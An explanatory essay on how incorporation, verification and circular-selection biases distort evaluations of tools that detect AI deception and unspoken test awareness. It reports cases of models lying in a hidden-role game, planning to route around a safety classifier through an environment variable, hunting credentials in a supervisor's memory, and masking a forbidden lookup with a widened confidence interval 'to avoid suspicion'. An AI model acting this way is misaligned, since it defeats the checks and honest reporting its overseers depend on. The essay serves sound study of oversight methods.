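One of the two scores is perfect by definition, and a team can raise the other without improving the tool. With an "or" reference, flagging more transcripts raises sensitivity. A tool that flagged 500 of the 1,000 transcripts at random would have a sensitivity of 91%. With an "and" reference, flagging fewer transcripts raises specificity, and a tool that flagged 10 at random would have a specificity of 99%.

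A majority vote biases the result less. If two judges and the tool have one vote each, the tool's vote matters only when the judges disagree. Suppose the judges agree that 90 transcripts are positive and 850 are negative, and split on the remaining 60. The random tool is automatically scored as right on those 60, but its apparent sensitivity rises only from 10% to about 16%.

### References that combine several tests

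Catalog of Bias notes that incorporation bias is most common when the reference standard is a composite, a fixed rule that combines several tests. Doctors use composites when no single test is good enough. Dendukuri and colleagues describe one that counts a child as having tuberculosis if any of four tests is positive: culture, microscope examination, chest X-ray or skin test.

A composite reference standard can be misleading even if it excludes the tool under evaluation. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Dendukuri and colleagues, 2018) shows that adding more tests can make the reference less accurate, which can make the new test's accuracy look too low or too high. Under an "or" rule, this happens because each added test brings its own false positives. Suppose a company counts a transcript as deceptive if any of five language-model judges flags it, and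 each judge wrongly flags 5% of honest transcripts. If their mistakes are independent, at least one judge will flag 23% of honest transcripts. In the collection of 10,000 transcripts with 200 deceptive ones, about 2,200 honest transcripts would be counted as deceptive. A tool that flagged exactly the 200 deceptive transcripts would then appear to have a sensitivity of 8%.

*Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) gives two conditions under which a composite of this kind is sure to improve on a single imperfect test. Each component must have perfect specificity, and the composite's errors must be unrelated to those of the tool under evaluation. Language-model judges are unlikely to meet the first condition, and a composite that contains the tool cannot meet the second.

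Karch, Koch and colleagues measured incorporation bias and verification bias on the same test in *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* (2016). The test checks spinal fluid for a protein called 14-3-3, a sign of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, which is a fatal brain disorder. Only an autopsy can settle the diagnosis, and few patients have one. The usual substitute requires dementia, other symptoms and a positive result on at least one of three tests, including the 14-3-3 test.

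Karch and colleagues simulated 378 scenarios with 5,000 patients each. Judging the test against the composite reference standard overestimated its specificity by up to 20 percentage points. Judging it only on patients who had an autopsy underestimated specificity by 7 to 24 points, because patients who were negative on both the test and the composite were the least likely to be autopsied.

Estimated sensitivity was nearly correct among the autopsied patients. Against the composite, it was too high in more than three-quarters of the scenarios, by up to 24 points, but in others it was up to 26 points too low. The table above has no such underestimates because the judge in that example was perfect. Adding the tool to the reference with an "or" or "and" rule can never lower its sensitivity or specificity below what the same judge would give alone, but either estimate can still fall below the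 true value if the rest of the reference makes enough mistakes. In the scenarios with low estimates, the composite wrongly diagnosed many healthy patients who had correctly tested negative for 14-3-3, and each of them counted as a miss.

### When reviewers can see the flag

A tool can influence the reference standard without being part of any formula. Suppose the company's reviewers read each transcript with the sentences that activated the "deception" feature highlighted. In one highlighted sentence, the model tells the user that its code "should work", and the reviewers wonder whether the model knew that it wouldn't. They would probably not question the same sentence in an unmarked transcript. This error is called review bias, and it occurs when the person applying one test knows the result of the other.

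Kohn and colleagues treat review bias as a kind of incorporation bias, while Pavlou and colleagues list it separately. Review bias usually raises both sensitivity and specificity, because reviewers accept some false alarms as real and overlook some of the tool's misses. But reviewers who distrusted the feature might reject correct flags, which would lower both figures. A flag may also lead reviewers to a real deception they would otherwise have missed. That makes the verdict on that transcript more accurate, but the comparison is still unfair if unflagged transcripts get a quicker reading.

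Kohn and colleagues describe a study designed to evaluate a blood test for heart failure in emergency patients. Two cardiologists made the final diagnosis without seeing the blood test, but they did see the chest X-rays. The study reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues point out that this shows only how much weight the cardiologists gave to heart size. Likewise, if reviewers can see a feature's activations, the evaluation measures how convincing they find the feature.

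A study with this bias can still be useful if the tool performs badly. Kohn and colleagues mention research on whether X-rays can detect a blocked or broken shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The neurosurgeons whose diagnosis was the reference standard had used the X-rays, which should have made the X-rays look more accurate than they were. The X-rays' sensitivity was still inadequate, so doctors can safely conclude that a normal X-ray does not rule out a faulty shunt. Researchers could just as easily reject a deception feature that missed half the cases even when reviewers could see its flags.

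### When the reference makes mistakes of its own

Hiding the flags does not make the reference correct. The effect of its mistakes depends on whether the tool makes the same ones.

Suppose the company uses a language-model judge that reads only the text, without access to the feature. It recognises 90% of deceptive transcripts and mislabels 2% of honest ones as deceptive, and its errors are unrelated to the feature's. Of the 10,000 transcripts, it labels 376 as deceptive, but 196 of those are honest. The feature flags about 118 of the 376, so its sensitivity appears to be 31% instead of the true 60%. Its measured specificity hardly changes. An imperfect reference with independent errors lowers both measured figures for any tool that works better than chance. When the behaviour is rare, even a small rate of false positives in the reference can make the sensitivity estimate far too low.

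The same thing happens in medicine. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* analysed five tests for campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, in 623 patient samples. The traditional reference test, growing the bacteria in a culture, misses a fair number of infections. When a newer test correctly detected one of these, it counted as a false alarm. Using culture as the reference made the sensitivity and specificity of all the newer tests look too low.

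Suppose the company compares the feature with a probe instead of a judge. The feature and the probe both respond to talk about lying as well as to actual lies, so both flag a summary of a novel about a con man, and the evaluation counts this as a correct detection. Say the probe flags 100 of the 200 deceptive transcripts and 400 honest ones, and the feature also flags 95 of those 100 and 350 of those 400. The feature's apparent sensitivity is 445/500, or 89%, and its apparent specificity is 98%. The probe is a far worse reference than the language-model judge, since it misses half the deception and four in five of its flags are wrong. But it gives the feature a much better score, because the two share most of their errors. The result is much the same as with incorporation bias, though it isn't strictly that, because the probe does not use the feature's output.

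Judging a tool against a related one usually makes it look better than it is, though not on every measure. Kohn and colleagues give an example with whooping cough. Of 212 patients with a severe cough, 27 had the disease. A genetic test detected 10 of them, a true sensitivity of 37%, and a culture detected 8. If culture is the reference standard, the genetic test's sensitivity appears to be 62.5%, because it detected 5 of the 8 patients with a positive culture. This figure is too high because the two tests tend to detect the same patients. The other 5 patients the genetic test correctly detected count as false alarms, so its specificity appears slightly too low.

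A team that knows its judge is imperfect might ask experts to read only the transcripts on which the judge and the tool disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, reports that experts typically advise against it because the estimates are biased. In the earlier example of the random tool, suppose the judge now finds 80 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flags 50 of the 900 other transcripts. Measured against this judge alone, the tool has a sensitivity of 10%, which is correct. Faultless experts then settle every disagreement, but they never see the 5 false alarms that the judge and the tool share or the 18 cases that both missed. Their review raises the tool's measured sensitivity to 17%, although its true sensitivity is still 10%.

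### Choosing the feature that best fits the examples

Researchers who use the same cases to choose a tool and to measure its performance will, on average, overestimate how good it is, even if the reference standard is perfect and fully independent. This error is called circular selection.

Suppose the company has no deception feature yet. It collects 10 deceptive and 10 honest transcripts, all correctly labelled, and searches an SAE with a million features for one that separates them. A useless feature ranks the 20 transcripts in random order, so each of the 184,756 possible sets of 10 is equally likely to come out on top. Only one of those sets contains all 10 deceptive transcripts, so among a million useless features, about five will separate the two groups perfectly by chance. Each would appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of 100% but would do no better than guessing on the next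 20 transcripts.

In a real SAE, many features would be inactive on all 20 transcripts and others would overlap, so fewer would separate the transcripts by chance. Using more transcripts also helps, since perfect separation by chance is almost impossible with 20 of each kind. But if a million features flagged those 40 transcripts by coin toss, about 90 features would still be right on at least 32 transcripts (80%).

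Neuroscientists call this double dipping. A brain scan measures activity in around 100,000 small blocks of tissue, and researchers often select the blocks that respond to something before analysing them in detail. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, examined all 134 functional brain scan papers published in five leading journals in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), the analysis was not independent of the selection, and another 20 did not give enough information to tell.

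They also showed how large the error can be. Volunteers had looked at pictures while performing one of two tasks, and the researchers tried to work out the task and the type of picture from the brain activity. They selected blocks of tissue using all the data, then trained a classifier on half the data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was above 90% for both the task and the type of picture, and it was just as high when they repeated the analysis on random numbers. When they selected the blocks without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of picture, so only the finding about the type of picture was real.

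The original analysis tested the classifier on separate data, but this safeguard failed because the selection had already used that data. A team would make the same mistake if it picked a feature using all its transcripts and then held some back to test a probe built on that feature.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think that all 57 papers were wrong in their main claims, and researchers argued heatedly about how much double dipping mattered. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, by Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, five researchers from different sides answered the same questions. They agreed that slight distortions were common and severe errors less so, and that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size. They disagreed about whether researchers should publish such estimates. Kriegeskorte and Edward Vul opposed publishing them, while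 Thomas Nichols would allow it if the estimates were clearly labelled and a valid test had detected the effect. Nichols also thought that circularity produced few false discoveries, and that failing to correct for the number of tests produced many more.

Nichols objected that research budgets are too small for everyone to run each experiment twice, once to locate an effect and once to measure it. This is a reasonable argument about brain scans, but a company can usually generate new transcripts cheaply. It is less obvious what makes new transcripts independent. The five researchers agreed that a claim about people in general requires new people, not just more scans of the same ones. By analogy, if all 10 deceptive transcripts come from one scenario about falsified accounts, more transcripts from that scenario can't show that a feature detects deception elsewhere.

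The problem persists in neuroscience. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that a related kind of circular reasoning, presenting existing knowledge as a new discovery, affected more than 3,000 studies in one branch of the field over a decade.

### Limiting false discoveries among features

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this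 better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe succeeded for a different reason, which is that even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains.

The paper recommends repeating an analysis on a randomised network or with shuffled labels. For the company's search, this would mean shuffling the labels on the 20 transcripts, finding the best of the million features again, and doing this 20 times. If the best feature for the real labels beats the best feature from every shuffle, the result is significant at the 5% level. The company's result could not pass this test with so few transcripts, because some feature would perfectly separate them under almost any labelling.

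Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposes a different control, using knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but a random procedure generates it without looking at the labels, so it adds no information about them. The method has three steps:

1. Train one classifier on the real features and their knockoffs together.
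2. For each feature, calculate W, the size of the classifier's weight on the feature minus the size of its weight on the knockoff.
3. Keep the features whose W is at or above a threshold *t*.

A useless feature is as likely to have a negative W as a positive one of the same size. The number of strongly negative values is therefore a good estimate of how many useless features have strongly positive values. The threshold is the smallest *t* for which

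(1 + number of features with W ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with W ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

where *q* is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept, meaning the average share of selected features that are useless.

Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews and an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on a very small language model. The method could not handle that many features, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. With *q* set to 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or below.

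The guarantee is weaker than it looks. It requires knowing how the features' activations are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated this distribution with a bell curve, which fits poorly when a feature is inactive on most texts. The 10% is also an average over many repetitions, so it doesn't establish that at most 13 of these 129 features are false. The filter also left 98% of the SAE's features untested, including any that are rarely active but informative.

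A feature can fail knockoff selection because its signal is weak or because another feature carries the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 383 features are noise or spurious correlations does not follow. Knockoffs also don't measure how well the selected features work. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy is circular because Enkhbayar measured it on the same sentences used to train the classifier. Knockoffs can reduce the number of features that make a shortlist by chance, but researchers need new transcripts to find out how often a feature on the list detects deception.

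### Both biases in one evaluation

Verification bias and incorporation bias can easily occur together, because a team that reads only flagged transcripts usually knows why they were flagged. Suppose the company's reviewers read the 610 flagged transcripts out of 10,000 and can see that the feature's label is "deception". They recognise all 120 real cases but also accept half of the 490 false alarms, so they confirm 365 flags. The positive predictive value then appears to be 60% when it is really 20%, and sensitivity again appears to be 100%.

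The next table separates the two errors. Where reviewers read only flagged transcripts, it assumes that the company counts all the others as honest.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Apparent rate of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 60% | 95% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Reviewers read only flagged transcripts | 100% | 95% | 20% | 1.2% |
| Reviewers read everything but see the label | 82% | 97% | 60% | 4.5% |
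| Both | 100% | 97% | 60% | 3.7% |

Selective checking alone does not distort positive predictive value, but letting checkers see the label distorts it more than it distorts any other measure. A cautious team that made no claim about sensitivity would still report a positive predictive value that was wrong by a factor of three.

Reading a random tenth of the unflagged transcripts and weighting the results would lower the sensitivity estimate from 100% to about 82%. That estimate would still be too high, because the reviewers accepted 245 false alarms and weighting treats those as real. Karch and colleagues found no mathematical correction for incorporation bias in the medical literature, only advice to take the test out of the reference standard or to exclude some patients. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* reviews studies in which the appearance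 of the tongue may have helped to define the condition it was meant to detect. It likewise concludes that no adjustment made when pooling the studies can make the test and the reference standard independent.

The company would have to collect new verdicts. If reviewers who did not know about the feature read a random 100 of the 365 confirmed transcripts, they would find deception in about 33.

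## Features that both define and detect a behaviour

A feature's name can be enough to cause incorporation bias, as the company's "deception" feature shows:

1. A language model reads texts that activate the feature, finds that most are about deceit, and labels it "deception".
2. The feature is active on a new transcript, in which the model tells a user that a data transfer "completed without problems". The log shows two warnings. The model may have lied, overlooked the warnings or thought them trivial.
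3. A researcher sees that the "deception" feature was active on that sentence and concludes that the model was deceiving the user.
4. The team adds the transcript to its list of deceptions that the feature caught.

As the list grows, the label looks more trustworthy, so the researcher relies on it more readily the next time. No transcript of this kind could count against the feature, because if the feature had been inactive, the researcher would have attributed the same sentence to carelessness and recorded a correct negative.

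Researchers need independent evidence at step 3, before anyone decides what the transcript shows. They could rerun the conversation with a question about the warnings, or check whether the model reports them when it has nothing to gain by leaving them out. Steps 1 and 2 aren't a problem by themselves, because a label is only a hypothesis and the activation is a fact about the model.

The circle can distort an evaluation even when most transcripts are easy to judge. Suppose reviewers sort the 10,000 transcripts without seeing the feature and can't decide about 650 of them:

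| Reviewers' judgment | Feature flags the transcript | Feature does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly deceptive | 60 | 40 |
| Clearly honest | 250 | 9,000 |
| Ambiguous | 300 | 350 |

Suppose also that 60 of the 300 ambiguous flagged transcripts and 40 of the 350 ambiguous unflagged ones really are deceptive, which gives the same true totals as before. If the team lets the feature settle every ambiguous case, sensitivity appears to be 90% (360/400) and positive predictive value appears to be 59% (360/610). The true figures are 60% and 20%, so the team overstates both measures even though the reviewers made no mistakes and the feature decided only 6.5% of the cases.

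Leaving out the ambiguous transcripts would give 60% and 19%, which is nearly right here only because the feature happens to catch the same share of obvious and ambiguous deceptions.

### Why independent evidence is scarce

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A false statement alone does not meet this definition, so anyone who labels an example as deceptive must also make a claim about what the model believed and wanted.

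Observers can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food or escape, and infer its belief from its action, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. If a model only converses, observers also have little chance to see it act contrary to what it says.

One of three problems Smith and colleagues describe is that deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. They discuss a model that summarised loan applications. It was rewarded in training for favouring some nationalities but penalised by a monitor for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This got past the monitor, but the model may have learned a habit without planning to conceal anything. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes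 about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

Role play causes a similar problem. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents under the White House, and the President asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK counts this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed there was a President to deceive. When they asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They acknowledge that the question itself may have made the model suspicious.

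The remaining problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to abandon the claim. When they instead told it to pretend to be Qwen, it returned to its real identity once they said it could stop role-playing. In the first case, Gemini may have sincerely believed the false claim.

If a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead the user, its response can generally be labelled deceptive, and Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. They call labelling from written reasoning useful but incomplete, and risky as a long-term solution. This method labels as honest every deception that the model does not spell out. Its labels also cannot be used to distinguish a tool that detects deception from one that responds to words about deception, since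 those words appear in every positive example.

Smith and colleagues also encountered the same circularity in a text-based form. In one MASK scenario, a church assistant admitted that the staff knew about rodents but invented reassuring details. MASK labelled the answer honest because it tests only whether the model denied that the staff knew. A language model that read the whole transcript classified the answer as deceptive, and they often preferred its verdicts to MASK's. But they point out that if researchers used those verdicts as the ground truth, the language model would score 100% by definition.

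Researchers want tools that read activations mainly for cases that the transcript leaves open. They might let the tool settle the label in those cases because the only other verdict may be "unknown". The experiments that Smith and colleagues recommend could also take days for one transcript, whereas the feature gives an immediate answer with a name in plain English.

### Active features read as awareness

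Section 4.5.3 of Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview examines cases in which early versions of the model took destructive or forbidden actions. Anyone can confirm the actions by reading the transcripts. Anthropic reports that SAE features active at the time often indicate some awareness that the action is unsafe or breaks rules. The evidence for that claim comes largely from the features' labels and an activation explainer.

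In one episode, the model tried to include an option that skips permission checks in a script it was writing, and a safety classifier blocked it. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate. A "policy violation" feature was active both when it first tried to include the option and when it accepted the block. The model then planned to work around the block by leaving the option out of the script but providing a place to insert it through an environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts. A comment would tell the user to add the option at launch.

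As the model wrote this comment, features related to evasion and secrecy were active, as was a feature for policy violations, although the text mentioned none of these. By contrast, the activation explainer's output from the moment of the first block described the task as legitimately requiring this pattern, and described leaving the option to the user as the right decision. The classifier also blocked the workaround, and the model then wrote a clean script.

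Anthropic concludes that the two tools agree. It interprets the secrecy features as tracking the model's circumvention of a check, and the explainer as showing that the model thinks this is acceptable. This may be correct, and it is more cautious than calling the model deceitful. But if the secrecy features can be active while a model openly documents a workaround it considers legitimate, their activity in another transcript does not show that the model knows it is doing wrong.

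The tools may also differ because the explanations came from the first block and the secrecy features from the later comment. Another possible reason is that environment variables often hold passwords, so a secrecy feature might be active even on scripts that use them for innocent purposes. Anthropic could test this by checking the same features on such scripts, but section 4.5.3 does not report that comparison.

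Even without the features, the written record supports part of the conclusion. The model acknowledged the classifier's block and then planned a way around it, which shows that it was aware of the block. The conclusion depends on the internal tools only for whether the model regarded the workaround as wrong.

Anthropic also treats inactive features as evidence. In a later episode, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search displayed the answer to its task. It submitted that answer and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion, reasoning openly that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". That reasoning is strong evidence of concealment, independent of the features. Anthropic judges that the original search was an accident, partly because no concerning features were active during it.

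The more often the features miss deliberate searches, the less their inactivity counts as evidence that a search was accidental. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the search was deliberate, and that the features are active in 60% of deliberate searches and 5% of accidental ones. Finding them inactive lowers the chance to about 10%. If they are active in only 10% of deliberate searches, finding them inactive lowers it only to 19%.

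### What steering adds

Anthropic looked at more than the features' labels. In another episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign it, so it searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was most active when the model proposed tools for copying that memory.

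Anthropic steered the model with this feature and used a second language model to judge how often the steered model continued the hunt. Suppressing the feature reduced the hunting because the model no longer considered searching the memory and used ordinary methods instead. Amplifying it also reduced the hunting because the model more often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused.

The refusals are evidence for the label. The judge assessed what the model did, so the feature's name did not decide the result. If amplifying a feature makes a model object that a task is unsafe, the feature probably relates to danger, not just to memory tools.

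The experiment does not show that the model was aware of the danger in the original transcript. Amplification pushes the feature above its natural level, and Anthropic suggests that the effect depends on the level. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, while stronger amplification suppressed it. Anthropic's explanation is that a weak signal brings the idea to mind and a strong one brings out its negative associations. That is plausible, but then either an increase or a decrease in the bad action would have fitted the label. In a stricter test, researchers would predict the direction of the effect at a given strength before running the experiment.

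Steering also cannot measure how often the feature is active during harmless work or inactive during dangerous work. The results may not last, since Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training.

A different analysis in the same section avoids this circularity. Anthropic compared the moments before a destructive action with the moments before the model paused to think, in otherwise similar transcripts. Directions for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions. The outcome here is an action recorded in the transcript, such as deleting files without permission, and the comparison could have shown no difference.

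### Deception features during known lies

Researchers can avoid this circularity by creating lies that they can identify without the feature. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Secret Agenda* with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden factions. They gave each model a written history of five rounds and told it that it led the Fascist side. In the sixth round, the other players demanded to know which side it was on. If it told the truth, it would probably lose. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them.

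All 38 models lied at least once, though Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so the study gives little information about how often each one lies.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked at features from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They found them by searching the automatically written labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". In most of the lies, four of these features were inactive:

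- "deception and betrayal"
- "deception and manipulation"
- "falsehoods in political speech"
- "misinformation in news contexts"

Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The four inactive features therefore had sensitivities below 50% on these examples, but we can't calculate the exact values because DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report activation counts. They also don't report how often the secrecy feature was active on honest answers. It might respond to any game with hidden roles.

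The researchers also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features, in a version of the game about snails and slugs. Turning any single deception feature all the way down did not make the model tell the truth about its side. The steering tool itself worked, since the same method could stop the model from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three features at once did occasionally prevent the lie, but it left the model barely coherent. Amplifying a feature for "People falling for deception or trickery" could produce lies where there had been none. A feature can indicate lying without causing it, so failing to control lying does not prove that a feature can't detect it. The inactive features are therefore the more relevant result for accuracy.

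If the team had defined deception by whether the features activated, it would have concluded that the models were mostly not deceiving, and the features would have looked accurate. The team could see the misses only because the prompt assigned each model its role, so the model's answer was demonstrably false.

Counting them as misses is open to a serious objection. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly, so it may be bluffing in a game rather than trying to deceive its user, which is the role-play problem again. In that case the deception features were correctly inactive. But anyone who defends the features this way needs evidence beyond their inactivity, such as proof that the same features are active when models lie outside games.

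DeLeeuw and colleagues report more success with unlabelled features in a simulated trading firm. Using 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade on inside information, they found features whose average activation differed between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. This is weak evidence about deception because the two groups differ in whether the model traded, and the best features had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Financial trading transactions". The researchers also chose the features using the same responses they used to show the separation, which is circular selection.

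*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) provides better evidence that SAEs retain useful information. It trained probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 27B, and probes that used SAE features performed about as well as probes that used the original activations, or slightly worse. A probe can combine many features, including ones whose labels never mention lying, so an SAE can still retain information about deception when a few features labelled for it don't activate.

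*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) had more success with steering. It used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate a step of the model's computation, and identified ten deception features that formed a connected cluster. Two of them, "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", had far more connections than the rest. The researchers predicted that this pair would have a strong effect and compared it with all 28 pairs from the other eight features. The pair scored 100% with negative steering, against an average of 45.8% for the other pairs, and 17.3% with positive steering, against 3.7%. The researchers chose the pair by its connections before comparing effects, which makes the test fairer than if they had chosen the pair that steered best. The result also suggests that searching for the word "deception" may be a poor way to find the features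 that matter.

### Explainers trained on other tools' answers

A tool's output can also become the standard for a new tool. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to describe SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B without reading example texts, using the automatically written labels on Neuronpedia as the training answers. Another language model then rated how similar the descriptions were to the Neuronpedia labels. On features held back from training, a trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76%, compared with 59% for copying the label of the most similar training feature.

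The 76% measures how well the explainer predicts Neuronpedia's label. If a feature is never active on algebra but its label is "maths", the explainer gets full marks for "maths" and fewer for the correct, narrower description.

Li and colleagues' results show that a high similarity score does not guarantee accuracy. They also scored the descriptions by simulation, the method described earlier. Neuronpedia's labels necessarily score 100% for similarity to themselves, but they scored only 43.3 out of 100 on simulation. The explainer scored 45.1, slightly more than the labels used as ground truth. Even this comparison is not fully independent, because the researchers had trained the simulator using Neuronpedia labels.

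They then examined 100 descriptions that had received a similarity score of zero. Poor Neuronpedia labels caused 43.5% of these scores, and only about 27% were due to clear mistakes by the explainer. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia labelled it as technical computing terms, while the explainer correctly described it as comparisons and contrasts. But like discrepancy analysis, a review of disagreements can't reveal cases where the explainer learned a wrong label and repeated it.

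The same study includes two tasks with a much better standard, in which an explanation was correct if it matched what the model did. In one, the researchers replaced some of a model's activations with activations from a similar sentence, for example about Rome instead of Paris, and recorded whether its answer changed. In the other, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question and again recorded whether the answer changed. After training, Qwen3 8B predicted the outcome exactly in 64% of cases in the first task and 83% in the second, up from 5% and 9%.

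These scores have a clear meaning, but they do not prove that the explainer reads activations. Li and colleagues trained a version for the first task that never received the activation, and it still got 60% right, so most of the explainer's success came from the rest of the question. They advise always checking such explanations with more rigorous methods in high-stakes uses. An explainer trained on Neuronpedia-style labels would be a poor check on the company's "deception" feature, since it would tend to repeat the label being checked.

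### When a feature can define what it measures

A defender of these methods could reply that scientists often define a quantity by the instrument that measures it. Doctors define high blood pressure as a reading above a certain level. Beyond checking that the cuff works, nobody asks for a separate test of whether a patient with high readings "really" has it. Likewise, a researcher may define "deception-feature activity" as an activation above a fixed threshold. Anthropic similarly defines unspoken awareness of being tested by what its internal tools suggest.

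This is harmless as long as the researcher makes no claim about accuracy and doesn't treat the technical quantity as the ordinary one. The company can truthfully report that its feature was active in 6.1% of transcripts. It can also track that figure during training, provided it keeps the same SAE and threshold, or use the feature to decide which transcripts to read. But it can't report that the model deceived users in 6.1% of transcripts, because the true figure is 2%. Calling the quantity "latent deception" encourages the same mistake, even if a footnote gives the technical definition.

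A quantity defined in this way can still become important. High blood pressure matters because people who have it suffer more strokes, which doctors can diagnose without measuring blood pressure. The company could check whether transcripts with high feature activity more often contain false reports that reviewers have confirmed independently of the feature. If they do, the feature is useful for predicting false reports, whatever its label.

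## When only the tool can see the condition: unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so developers try to measure how often models recognise tests. They usually search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test".

Searching transcripts misses a model that notices the test and says nothing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was under evaluation in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But when the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of the evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Someone who had only searched the transcripts would have thought the newer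 model was less aware.

Asking the model afterwards whether it suspected a test isn't a sound reference standard either. The question itself may raise the suspicion, or lead the model to combine clues it hadn't combined while answering, and a deceptive model could lie. The target behaviour is a suspicion that the model has while it writes its answer but never mentions. Anthropic tries to detect it with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), and nobody has a direct way to check the result.

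### How a natural language autoencoder works

The two models in an NLA, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, both start as copies of the target, the model under study.

1. The target reads a text, and researchers record its activation *h* at one token. For test awareness, they use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed instruction, with *h* in place of the numbers that would normally represent one of the words. It writes an explanation *z* made up of four or five short fragments.
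3. The reconstructor reads *z*, without the original text, and produces an activation *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts both models to make *ĥ* closer to *h*.

The quantity that training minimises is the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward when the loss is smaller. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and Anthropic's NLAs score between 0.6 and 0.8.

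Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Claude to read a text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" where the text stopped. The verbaliser learned from another model's guesses how to describe thoughts. A penalty for drifting too far from this style keeps the explanations readable.

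*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses an invented explanation to show how a false claim can survive this training. The explanation has two claims: that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it reflects the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, in which case the second could be false without making the reconstruction worse. "The model suspects a test" is like the second claim because it describes what the model is doing rather than what it has read.

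### From explanations to flagged transcripts

The NLA generates an explanation of about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript would take too much compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead choose 50 random tokens from the model's responses. A separate language model, the grader, labels whether each explanation shows awareness of being tested, and the transcript counts as aware if any of the 50 explanations does.

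Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This is good evidence that the grader reads explanations much as people do, but it does not show that the explanations are true or that false alarms are rare enough for this rule. If 0.1% of explanations are false alarms and the errors are independent, the rule will wrongly flag 1 − 0.999^50 of transcripts, or about 5%. Even if the researchers had agreed with the grader on all 186 explanations, the error rate could still have been 1.6%, which could flag more than half of all transcripts.

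The next table shows how strongly the result depends on the rule. It assumes that positive explanations are scattered independently through the transcript.

| Share of explanations that are positive | Any of 10 tokens | Any of 50 tokens | Any of 200 tokens | At least two of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% | 9% |
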